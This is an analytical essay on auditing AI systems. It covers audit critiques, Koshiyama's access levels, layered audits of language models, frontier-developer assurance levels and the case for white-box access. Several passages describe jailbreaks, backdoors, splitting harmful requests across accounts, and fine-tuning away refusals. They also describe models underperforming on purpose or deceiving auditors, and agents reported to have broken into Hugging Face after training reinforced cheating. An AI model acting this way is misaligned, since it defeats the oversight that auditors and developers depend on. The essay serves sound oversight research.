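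Other critics, like Kaminski, want legislators to ask whether a system should exist at all. Their main example is facial recognition. Legislators and companies responded with transparency, ethical principles, bias reduction and consent requirements, while companies were collecting photos of people's faces from across the web. Reducing bias may even have made the problem worse, since a system that recognises everyone equally well is more useful to anyone who wants to track people. An audit that certified the system's accuracy would then help to promote a dangerous product.

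Hartzog and colleagues would ban the most dangerous systems. For other systems, they propose duties of care and loyalty, and a right for individuals to sue. They adapt the duty of loyalty from the law governing relationships such as that between doctor and patient. It would forbid a company from exploiting people who depend on it.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of the technology industry, published a similar critique in 2023. It explained that companies might welcome audits because they can treat a required procedure as a business expense, while a ban may put them out of business. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all publicised their own audit tools. At a congressional hearing in 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce called prescriptive regulation premature and supported voluntary frameworks.

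Companies can also abandon internal work when they lose interest. Twitter dissolved its ethics and accountability team after Elon Musk bought the company, and Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023. Reformers often propose involving the communities a system affects, but the institute objects that this gives more work to the people with the fewest resources.

It also expresses doubt that auditors can examine the largest platforms in any general way. Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA said she would never take on the job of "auditing Facebook", because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template.

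The best reply to these critics is that firm limits also need someone to check whether companies obey them. If the law forbade hiring tools from judging applicants by their faces, a vendor of software that analyses video interviews could say that it looks only at the words, and a regulator would have to examine the software to check. Enforcing a duty of loyalty would take even more investigation, because evidence that a company designed a product to exploit its users is likely to be inside the company.

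Both groups of critics accept some of this. Hartzog and colleagues call audits necessary but insufficient. The AI Now Institute contrasts broad audits with narrower inspections by regulators, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the algorithms of the travel website Trivago. It prefers these inspections because the regulator tested for a clearly defined violation and could draw on other evidence, including testimony from executives. These inspections are also audits, and the institute itself uses that word for the Trivago case. Its objection is to audits without a clear legal standard behind them.

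The claim that audits displace firmer rules is harder to support. The Chamber of Commerce's testimony is good evidence of what businesses wanted, but it does not show that legislators would otherwise have passed bans. Two of the texts Kaminski compared, the draft EU AI Act and the Washington bill, combined prohibitions with assessments. The critics are right, though, that an auditor cannot decide whether a product should exist. If a legislature has doubts about facial recognition, it should settle them before writing an audit requirement, because vendors will present a successful audit as permission.

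### The objection from cost

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks such requirements are too demanding. In *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, written for his newsletter Hyperdimensional after the US election of November 2024, he criticised a group of state laws and bills modelled on civil rights law, including one that Colorado had already passed. They required developers, and many businesses that only used AI, to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan before deployment. Ball does not discuss independent audits, but his argument would apply to any examination that every business had to arrange before it could use a general-purpose model.

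He imagines a dentist with a small practice who asks a new AI model to help with her paperwork. Within a minute it has designed a system that would cut the time her office spends on forms by 80%. It has also built a statistical model that predicts patients' future dental needs, and a pricing model that could raise her revenue by 11 to 14%. Since these changes could affect what some protected group pays for treatment, she probably has to write an assessment. It must describe the purpose, intended uses and benefits of the AI, but she hardly knows what the AI can do. She could find out by using it in her practice, but she isn't allowed to do that until she has written the assessment.

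Ball predicts that larger firms under such a law would have central management make all decisions about AI, discourage experiments, keep outdated plans to avoid new paperwork, and monitor their employees' use of AI. AI would then spread more slowly, and society would lose much of the benefit. He would exempt general-purpose models such as ChatGPT from these laws entirely and limit the definition of algorithmic discrimination to intentional discrimination.

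These are forecasts, and Ball offers no estimate of what an assessment would cost. He also concedes that an assessment is plausibly sensible when a bank trains a model on its past loans to predict who will repay, because those loans may reflect old discrimination and the project is slow and expensive anyway.

He answers much of his own example with that concession. The pricing model is a narrow statistical model that would affect what people pay for an essential service, much like the bank's. A law could leave the dentist's paperwork alone and require a check on the pricing model before it changed anybody's bill. One reader replied to the essay that a dentist who transformed her business without understanding the system would be acting irresponsibly anyway. If many dentists bought the same pricing product, its vendor could commission one audit for all of them, although that audit would not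 cover changes each practice made for itself.

Ball's proposal to consider only intentional discrimination is less persuasive. Amazon's abandoned recruitment system learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's" from ten years of applications in which most of the successful candidates were men, and nobody had to intend that result. Under Ball's definition, a vendor whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.67 would have nothing to correct unless someone proved that the vendor meant to exclude women. He points out that people could still sue over unequal effects under existing civil rights law, but they could do so only after the tool had rejected them.

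His objection is strongest for a general-purpose model with no settled use, because hundreds of thousands of small businesses cannot each investigate what it might do. This is a good reason to examine the developer, which knows far more about the model than a dentist does, and to give the dentist duties only when she uses the model for a decision such as pricing.

Colorado's 2024 law will not take effect, so it cannot show whether Ball's predictions were right. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that on May 14, 2026 the governor signed a replacement that is due to take effect on January 1, 2027 and drops the earlier duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The replacement also drops the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Consumer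 Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) says the new law emphasises disclosures to consumers, explanations after an unfavourable decision, rights to correct information, and human review.

This outcome does not fit the theory that procedures crowd out firm limits, since the legislature dropped the assessments and the duty of care together. It also separates two things Kaminski wanted to combine, because Coloradans will have new individual rights but the law will not require companies to assess beforehand how their systems treat people as a group.

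## Auditing a single system: the framework of Koshiyama and colleagues

A legislature that requires audits of hiring tools also has to decide what the auditors will do. Koshiyama and colleagues describe one of the fuller procedures for auditing a single system. They published their paper in *Royal Society Open Science* in May 2024, but had released an earlier version in 2021, before ChatGPT. The framework largely assumes a model trained for one job, so it is well suited to a tool that ranks job applicants.

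The lead authors, Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim, founded Holistic AI in 2020. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) lists them as co-chief executives and includes audits of AI systems among the company's services. Holistic AI's *Adriano Koshiyama*, a company biography, names Unilever as a client, and at least one of the paper's 22 authors is affiliated with Unilever. These ties don't make the procedure wrong, but the paper also predicts "exponential growth" in algorithm auditing, a service its lead authors sell.

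### Twenty checks

The framework divides the work into four activities. During development, the team that builds the system documents it. During assessment, the auditor tests how it behaves. During mitigation, people fix the faults the auditor found. The last activity is assurance, the declaration of conformity. For a full audit of the ranking tool, the auditor would interview the developers and the business staff about their goals, then examine the system with the developers and write a report with recommendations. The vendor would make the changes, and a second audit would check whether they had worked.

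Listing development and mitigation as parts of an audit is odd, because the auditee does most of the work in both. Koshiyama and colleagues assume that auditors will recommend repairs, but do not settle whether auditors may insist on a particular one. An auditor who insisted would later have to judge her own advice.

Assessment covers five stages of building a system, and at each stage the auditor checks four properties. Explainability means that users and developers can understand the system's decisions. Robustness means that it is accurate, safe and hard to tamper with. Fairness means that it does not treat individuals or groups unfairly, and privacy means that it does not leak personal or critical data. Together they make twenty checks:

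| Stage | Explainability | Robustness | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and task setup | How the team collected and labelled the data | Accuracy of the data | Balance of groups in the data | Data protection impact assessment |
| Preparing the variables | A dictionary of variables | How the team constructed them | Variables that represent groups fairly | Using no more data than necessary |
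| Choosing a model | Complexity of the model | Validation | Limits on unfairness during training | Noise that hides any one person's data |
| Processing and reporting results | Tools that help explain results | Attempts to fool the model | Measures of bias | Attempts to recover personal data from the model |
| Deployment | Interface and documentation | Detecting changes in the data | Live monitoring of bias | Limits on users' queries |

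To follow the fairness column for the ranking tool, the auditor would first ask how many women were among the past applicants in the vendor's data. She would then look for variables that stand in for sex, such as membership of a women's sports team. At the third stage, she would ask whether the vendor had considered gaps between groups when it chose a model. She would calculate the impact ratio only at the fourth stage, and an auditor who reports nothing else has made one of the framework's twenty checks. Somebody has to keep measuring the ratio after the launch.

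The paper has a matching table of repairs. If most of the past applicants were men, the vendor could look for other sources of data, limit unfairness during training, or adjust the results afterwards. Some methods of adjustment treat each group's results differently, which is legally dangerous for American employers. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site with figures credited to Holistic AI, warns that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids changing scores on the basis of protected characteristics. It adds that an audit of outcomes alone would not detect such changes, because the adjusted results would seem fair.

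In their later summary for the OECD, Koshiyama and colleagues added a fifth property, efficacy, to cover the risk that a system does its intended job badly, particularly on new data. The addition was sensible, because a tool that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 but be useless to the employer. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screeners, also treats competence separately from bias.

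### Seven levels of access

How many of these checks an auditor can make depends on what the vendor lets her see. People usually distinguish black-box access, where she sees only a system's inputs and outputs, from white-box access, where she also sees its parameters and inner workings. Koshiyama and colleagues speak instead of "shades of grey" and divide the range into seven levels.

In their notation, a model *f* with parameters *θ* turns an input *x* into a prediction *f(x)*. Training adjusts *θ* to reduce a loss *L*, which measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes *y*. The levels reveal these components roughly one at a time:

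| Level | What the auditor newly gets | Typical use | Appropriate oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Checklists and documents, but no contact with the model | Sales forecasting | Guidelines |
| 2. Model | Predictions *f(x)* for inputs she makes up | Cyber security | External auditing or certification |
| 3. Input | The real inputs *x* from training and validation | Recruitment | External auditing |
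| 4. Outcome | The recorded outcomes *y* | Credit scoring | External auditing |
| 5. Parameters | The power to change *θ* | Facial recognition | External auditing |
| 6. Learning goal | The loss *L* and the training procedure | Algorithmic trading | Internal or external auditing |
| 7. White box | The type of model and every other detail | Self-driving vehicles | Internal auditing |

With process access alone, the auditor of the ranking tool can discover that nobody compared selection rates for men and women. If the vendor claims that it did compare them and found no gap, she cannot verify the claim.

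At Level 2, she can run the tool on invented applications. Matched pairs could show that it treats equally qualified people differently. She might also learn, by changing one detail at a time, that a gap in employment counts against an applicant more than a missing degree. She still cannot say how much this matters in practice, because she does not know what the real applicants are like.

At Level 3 she gets the applications that the vendor used to train and validate the tool. She can run them all through it, so the impact ratio of 0.67 now describes real applicants. But she cannot tell whether the tool picks good candidates, because she has no record of how any of the applicants performed in the job.

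She gets that record at Level 4. She can then compare the tool's predictions with later performance reviews and check whether it overlooks capable women more often than capable men. If it had recommended 80% of the men who went on to do well but only 60% of the women, selection rates alone could not have revealed the difference. Her evidence would still be incomplete, because there are no performance reviews for people the employer never hired.

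Koshiyama and colleagues place New York City's law on hiring software at Level 4, which seems too high. The law requires a comparison of selection rates, which an auditor can make at Level 3 by their definitions. The confusion may come from the word "outcome", which can mean either the tool's decision or what later happened to the applicant.

At Level 5, the auditor can change the tool's parameters and see how the rankings change. If tiny changes move the impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.85, she should put little trust in either figure, and a routine update could undo a repair.

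At Level 6, she can see what the vendor trained the tool to do. It may have learned to predict performance reviews, or to imitate past recruiters, in which case it may have copied the gap between men and women from their decisions. She can also retrain the tool towards the same goal with a limit on the gap, and measure how much accuracy it loses.

With white-box access, she sees how the vendor arrived at this model. She might discover that the vendor tested another model with a much smaller gap and rejected it for being 1% less accurate. She could also find the line of code that adds points to women's scores before anyone calculates an impact ratio.

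### Why should only insiders see everything?

The last column of the table of levels is the weakest part of the framework. Koshiyama and colleagues say white-box access and full oversight are necessary where risks are medium to high. They also say white-box access is more appropriate for internal auditors and in-house consultants, because it may require agreements on confidentiality, intellectual property and data. Together, these recommendations leave outsiders least able to check the riskiest systems.

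An outsider who stopped at Level 6 could still run most of the tests, though some would rest on assumptions about the type of model. More seriously, the outsider would not see the record of how the company chose that model and which warnings it set aside. Insiders can read that record but may not be free to act on it, as Boeing's experience with the 737 MAX suggests.

The paper's reason for the restriction is practical but not very strong, given how much financial auditors already see. Reserving the deepest access for insiders also suits a company that sells software for internal use, and Holistic AI's *Our Foundation* advertises a "governance platform" for large businesses. But worries about trade secrets are common enough to explain the recommendation without a commercial motive.

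### Who settles the trade-offs?

The four properties can conflict, and Koshiyama and colleagues write that in trustworthy AI "hardly is there a solution, only trade-offs to be managed". One of their charts plots many versions of a system by accuracy and by statistical parity, measured here as the difference between two groups' selection rates. Only three versions meet both of their conditions for acceptance, which are a difference between −0.1 and 0.1 and a performance of at least 0.53.

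Those limits allow large relative disparities between groups. The ranking tool selects 20% of women and 30% of men, a difference of −0.1, so it would just pass, even though its impact ratio of 0.67 is well below the four-fifths threshold. A tool that selected 1% of women and 6% of men would pass comfortably, with a difference of −0.05, although men would be six times as likely to be selected.

The paper does not say who has the authority to set such limits. It suggests that the designer find them by talking to "business and end users" and by studying regulations, standards and best practice. Elsewhere, it says the right balance depends partly on the organisation's values and appetite for risk. For a ranking tool, the business is the vendor or the employer and the end users are recruiters. The list omits the applicants, who bear most of the risk. An auditor could at least report who chose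 the limits, whom they consulted and which alternatives they rejected.

### Starting earlier, or adding layers

Koshiyama and colleagues' repairs are all ways to improve a system. An earlier framework left more room for abandoning one. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed an internal audit that follows a product from the first proposal to the decision to launch. Most of them worked at Google. Their criterion is the company's own declared principles for AI, and the audit has five stages:

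1. In scoping, the auditors review the product's purpose and assess its likely effects on society.
2. In mapping, they interview the people involved and begin to list the ways the product could fail, a method they borrow from safety engineering.
3. They then collect the documentation, and may require engineers to write whatever is missing.
4. In testing, they try to provoke the failures that worry them most, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
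5. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers.

Raji and colleagues illustrate this with an invented consultancy and its two clients. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. During mapping, the auditors realise that the booth may fail autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling. The company could retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the feature off until a customer turns it on. The other client wants a tool that screens for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could end in a child's death, so the company might suspend or cancel the project.

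This partly answers Kaminski's complaint that risk regulation takes for granted that a technology will be used. But the auditors work for the company, which also wrote the principles they apply. Raji and colleagues admit that such auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and see internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks. Kim and colleagues designed their framework for outside assessors partly to avoid this conflict. They tried it on two real systems, a private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance.

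Mökander and three co-authors faced a different problem in *Auditing large language models*. One company often trains a language model and many others build products on it, so no single audit can cover everything. They therefore propose audits at three layers. Suppose that the ranking tool's vendor builds it on another company's language model:

- A governance audit examines the company that developed the model. The auditor reviews how it manages quality and risk, creates a record of its design decisions, and establishes who is responsible for what.
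- A model audit tests the language model before release. The authors suggest at least four subjects: performance, robustness, truthfulness, and how easily someone could extract the training data.
- An application audit examines the ranking tool itself. The auditor asks whether its purpose is lawful and within the uses the developer intended, and then studies its effects on applicants before and after launch.

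Each audit informs the others. If the model auditor found that the model misreads résumés by people who write in a second language, the application auditor would know to test for that. The application auditor's findings would go back to the developer, and a governance auditor would check that the developer had a way of acting on them.

The co-authors borrow Koshiyama and colleagues' levels of access but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about who should have them. They want outside auditors at all three layers, with the deepest access for the governance auditor, who would sign confidentiality agreements and could then look at high-risk projects that the company would not discuss in public. An application auditor can often manage with black-box access. This arrangement is better because it shows that outsiders can have deep access without publishing what they see.

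The seven levels have a flaw, which is that they measure access to the model and access to the company on a single scale. Koshiyama and colleagues treat an auditor who has only documents as the least informed, whereas Mökander and his co-authors include access to a company's documents and staff in their highest level. An auditor can have one kind of access without the other, for example by knowing every parameter of a model but nothing about the managers who approved it, so a contract or law should specify each kind separately.

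The three layers also depend on companies cooperating with their auditors, which is a weakness. Another is that a model audit cannot show that a ranking tool is fair, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the context and the country. The co-authors would require governance and model audits but use application audits more selectively, though any sensible selection would have to include hiring.

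### General-purpose models and agents

A vendor that builds on another company's language model may itself have only black-box access, meaning it sends in a résumé and a set of instructions and gets back a score. In that case, it cannot give an auditor any deeper access to the model.

Even if the model's developer gave auditors full access, the middle levels of access would no longer provide the same information. The training data would be a vast collection of general text instead of job applications, and for much of the training, the recorded outcomes would be the next words in that text instead of performance reviews. The learning goal would explain little about why the model prefers one applicant to another.

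The auditor therefore has to look at how the vendor set up the model. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of four language models with 210 résumés and 14 job descriptions, treats readiness for deployment as a property of the whole configured system, including its screening rules, prompts and permissions. It notes that when a model compares two résumés, their order can change which one it selects. Two employers who use the same model with different settings may therefore need separate audits.

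Replacing the model can also invalidate an audit's finding. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited fourteen language models with the matched résumés of the older field experiments, using 24,024 paired postings per model. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to advance a candidate to a phone screen. The direction of racial bias reversed between generations of models. An employer who corrected for bias against one group and then upgraded the model might end up with bias against the other.

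Deep access is still useful for these models. Simple instructions to avoid bias can work well in controlled tests, and *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) examined whether they still work once the prompt includes realistic details about the job. It proposed altering the models' internal representations instead, which left minimal bias in all four models tested. Making that change, or checking it properly, requires more than black-box access.

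Agents, models that act through tools such as email and databases, fit the framework even less well. *AgentAudit* (2026) points out that an agent also has a planner, a memory and connections to other software, and that an attacker can exploit any of them. It proposes auditing the record of each step the agent takes, because checking the final answer is no longer enough.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) specify that such a record must let an auditor determine what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. The auditor must also be able to trust that nobody has altered the record. For example, an agent might rank applicants and email the rejections, under a rule that a recruiter must approve each one first. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from it whether the agent broke the rule.

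None of the seven levels includes a record like this. With white-box access, the auditor could see how the vendor built the agent, but not what it did to a particular applicant. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking each action beforehand and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds. But the vendor has to install the system before the agent starts work, because an auditor cannot fully recreate missing evidence later.

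An auditor may even find it hard to say what the system is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, reports that even basic questions, such as who develops the most influential agents and in which fields people deploy them, have no clear answers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) would have the auditor first list every agent involved, its tools, memory and credentials, and the other agents to which it can delegate work, and then map who deploys, hosts and pays for each agent and who can give it instructions. The auditor of an ordinary ranking tool could usually learn all that from the vendor's contract.

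## Auditing a whole company: the four assurance levels

"The system" is even harder to define when the auditee is a frontier developer, because such a company runs many versions of its models at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes auditing the company instead. The paper is by 47 co-authors and Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, the auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information".

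The second task matters because a company may claim only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system", to use the paper's example. The task adds outside criteria, such as the law and industry best practice, to the company's own policies.

The authors want auditors to carry out both tasks for four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as fraud, cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons.
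- Unintended behaviour, as when a model permanently deletes important files.
- Information security, including the theft of a model's parameters or of customers' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or help with self-harm.

They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or did little harm, though past incidents are weak evidence about new kinds of harm. They deliberately left out broader changes, such as people losing skills because AI does their work. By their reading, the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not cover the fourth category, so an auditor who checked only for compliance with those laws would skip it.

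### Why testing one model is not enough

The main argument for auditing a whole company is that a correct finding about one system can lead people to a wrong conclusion about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an "abstraction error" and describes four ways it can happen.

An auditor may examine only the company's safest system. A developer also has unfinished versions, special versions for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Her report on the public chatbot could be true even if an internal research model is far more dangerous.

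The system may also change while the model stays the same. Somebody might connect the system to a new tool, relax a filter, or change which requests go to which model. The authors call this configuration drift.

A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request may still help a user who splits the work into innocent-looking pieces and sends them from several accounts. Researchers have demonstrated this, and attackers have since done it. Conversely, a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk under strong controls.

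Finally, a company may have poor security on its own computers even if it protects its public product well. A thief who copied a model's parameters could run the model without any of the company's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

To avoid these errors, the auditor would study the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for its computing power may be training or running a model the auditor doesn't know about. Studying governance helps her judge the rest of the evidence, since a risk report deserves less trust if the people who wrote it were under pressure to approve a launch.

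A case from later in 2026 supports this argument. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed its records after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. An auditor who saw only the finished model might have caught it cheating, but could not have seen how the company's training had encouraged it.

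The paper goes too far in saying that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model would be fully credible only if someone had audited that model too. This is true for some claims, but an auditor can measure a ranking tool's impact ratio without knowing anything about the developer of the underlying model.

### From limited to very high assurance

A thorough examination of a whole company would be slow and expensive, and not every purpose requires one. The authors therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. They give these figures as loose estimates:

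| Level | Assurance | Length of the work | Cost | When feasible, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Moderate | Months, at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

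The forecasts for AAL-2 and above depended on investment. To see what each level adds, suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop its model from helping people write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system through an API, the interface that customers' software uses. She gets several versions of the model, can switch some safety filters on and off, and can read the model's written reasoning. The company also gives her an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart, interviews with a few key staff, and formal statements about its practices, which she largely accepts without checking. She would first switch off the filters to find out whether the model can write ransomware, because if it can't, there is nothing for the filters to stop. Then she would switch them back on and try to get past them. If she failed, she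 could report that in three weeks she had found no way to get working ransomware from this system. A more skilled attacker might still find one, and she would be relying on the company's assurance that customers get the version she tested.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She can see some of the model's inner workings, remove any safeguard, read samples of the company's logs and records of past incidents, and interview staff from several departments. She also reads the full safety case, the company's structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. To check the ransomware claim, she would repeat some of the company's tests, which could reveal that it had reported only favourable results. She would also look for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, and check that its statistical "signature" matched that of the model customers use.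 She could then conclude that the safeguards on this product work as the company described, and that the company followed its own procedure when it released the model. But she assumes that the parts she sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her, so she could easily miss an unfiltered copy in a department she never visited.

At AAL-3, the auditor may examine anything in the company. She has white-box access to every model and stays for years, reviewing major decisions as the company makes them. She could use records of computing power to find any large training run that the company had not disclosed. She could now identify every model in the company that can write ransomware, including any that engineers use without filters, and check who can access each one and how well the company guards its parameters. Automated monitoring would alert her if somebody relaxed a filter.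 Her conclusion would cover the whole company and stay current, but it would still depend on the monitoring working as intended and on at least one of the auditors being honest and competent.

AAL-4 is for people who expect the company to cheat whenever it can. Its designers took the standard from arms control, and think it might one day be needed to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. The company's chips would produce signed evidence of their configuration and operation. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections and take some hardware apart to look for tampering, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power. The auditors' conclusion about ransomware would then hold even if the company wanted to sell an unfiltered copy in secret. The auditors could still miss a new method of evasion or an undiscovered flaw in the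 cryptography.

For the ransomware claim, the two highest levels mostly help auditors find what the company has hidden. They do much less to show that no criminal will ever discover a new way past the filters, because the company doesn't know about it either. A perfectly honest company could pass an AAL-4 audit and still be wrong about its safeguards. For a claim about misuse, readers also need to know how hard the auditors tried to break the safeguards and how skilled they were at it.

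### What the higher levels still need

The January 2026 paper places the best existing practice at AAL-1. It lists among the first audits at that level a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible.

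At the higher levels, the auditor must be confident that the company has left out nothing important. This is difficult because an employee can carry a model's parameters out of a data centre on a USB stick. Two proposed remedies are bounties for whistleblowers and technical methods for proving how a company used its computing power.

Another obstacle is that the auditor needs the information the company most wants to protect. In principle, a company could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement about a model without revealing anything else about it, but these proofs still take too much computing power to be practical at this scale. Google DeepMind (2026) announced progress on a related problem in August, when AVERI and others tested a small Gemini model with questions that Google could not see. As MINT Research points out, the evaluators could not inspect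 all the code, and Google's own services verified that the agreed code was running, so a very sceptical outsider would still have to trust Google.

Auditors would also have to monitor the company constantly, since anyone with the right permissions can disable a safeguard in a moment. The AAL proposal mentions data diodes, devices that could send a small, agreed amount of information out of a data centre without letting any commands in. A simpler solution is to put auditors inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and the most important banks. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that developers begin this now, and reports that the heads of frontier companies have committed to it. Four of its eight authors also worked on the AAL proposal, so it is not an independent endorsement. Embedded evaluators could bring a company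 much closer to AAL-3 without new technology. But their access might still be too limited, because GovAI describes it as "employee-like" and few employees are allowed to examine whatever they choose.

The model may also try to deceive the auditors. In January 2026 the authors thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could plan sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. Those few months had passed by December. If a model can interfere with the monitoring, an AAL-3 auditor can no longer assume that it works.

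### Can auditors tell the levels apart?

The boundary between the two lowest levels is blurred. An AAL-1 audit can last a few months, and an AAL-2 audit may take no longer. An AAL-1 auditor is supposed to have black-box access, and an AAL-2 auditor "gray-box" access, which includes some view of the model's workings. But an AAL-1 auditor may also read the model's written reasoning and raw output scores, both of which the paper's glossary lists as examples of gray-box access.

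Each level also combines several elements, such as time, access, methods and independence, and an audit can be strong on one but weak on another. For example, an audit by a team that had white-box access for three weeks would not fit any of the four levels. It would be sensible to grade an audit by its weakest element or to report each element separately.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) faced a similar problem. It proposed six quality tiers for developers' written safety policies, but acknowledged that graders might struggle to distinguish them and would have to make many judgement calls. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the AAL paper "provides only a vision" and lacks the detail of real auditing standards. One useful test would be to give two teams the same audit file and see whether they assign the same level.

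### What a grade leaves out

A grade could also make people overconfident, because a number from one to four looks like a safety score even though an auditor could establish at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. The authors expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before publication, so the public would seldom see such a result. Most published reports would combine a favourable conclusion with a number that readers may misunderstand.

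The risk is greatest at AAL-1. The paper acknowledges that some other professions would not call such limited work an audit, but includes it because it is better than a company's own assessment. That is reasonable, but a developer could truthfully announce that it had passed a frontier AI audit after three weeks of tests on one model. The paper's summary says that auditors at the highest level, AAL-4, can "rule out the possibility of materially significant deception", although the paper later says that no system of verification gives absolute guarantees.

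A high assurance level also cannot make up for a weak criterion. An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company had followed an inadequate policy. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that developers' published safety policies leave dangerous gaps. MIRI, a research institute, considers disaster the most likely outcome of building superintelligence, but the problem of weak criteria does not depend on that view.

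Despite these problems, the levels are worth having. Without them, a company can call both three weeks of API testing and three years of unrestricted access an "independent audit". A report should always state the level together with the verdict and the criterion.

### The authors' interests

Many of the 48 authors work for organisations that would sell, conduct or rely on audits. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce evaluate models, UL Solutions tests and certifies products, and the AI Underwriting Company works on insurance for AI. The paper's first page lists these affiliations, with a note that an author need not endorse every claim. Brundage names the AI Underwriting Company and Fathom, which also has an author on the paper, among AVERI's donors. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers, according to MINT Research, but accepts free use of their models. Brundage told Fortune (2026)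 that AVERI is a think tank and is not looking for corporate customers.

These ties have little bearing on the argument about abstraction errors, which readers can judge for themselves. They matter more for the recommendations that would create demand for audits, such as requiring them for government purchases and funding research on AAL-3 and AAL-4. They also matter for the grading, since three of the paper's authors work at METR, whose own review the paper counts as an audit. But that review received the lowest grade, and the paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" and limits on consulting, neither of which a firm that only wanted more business would welcome.

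Dean Ball, the critic of compulsory impact assessments, is also listed as an author. His involvement suggests that the proposal appeals to people who dislike heavy regulation, although he also advises AVERI. Because the higher levels cost so much more, a legislature or regulator that does not sell audits should choose the level.

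## How much access an auditor needs

Each assurance level gives the auditor more access than the one below it, on the assumption that more access supports firmer conclusions. Google took a different view when it lobbied the European Union over a draft of the AI Act in 2021. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this claim unsubstantiated and argue nearly the opposite in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

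### The case against black-box audits

An auditor with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs to a language model, so she has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues say she is therefore likely to miss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. She cannot test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. If the developer knows her questions in advance, it can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

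An auditor with white-box access can use gradients, which show how a small change to an input would change the model's output. She can follow them towards an input that makes the model fail, rather than guessing. Researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by attacking an open model in this way and then trying the same prompts on the closed ones. Auditors without white-box access can therefore get some of its benefit, but only if the open and closed models share a weakness.

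An auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples she chooses. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of that training. Fine-tuning therefore helps the auditor find out what the model could do for someone who stole it or got past its safeguards.

Black-box tests are weakest when the auditor wants to show that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a model that might adapt its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't do this. With access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, she can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, she has better evidence that the model is not responding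 to the user's politics, although a better classifier might succeed.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. An auditor who knows what the company has already tested can spend her time on something else. Their categories separate outside-the-box access from access to the model, which the seven levels of Koshiyama and colleagues do not.

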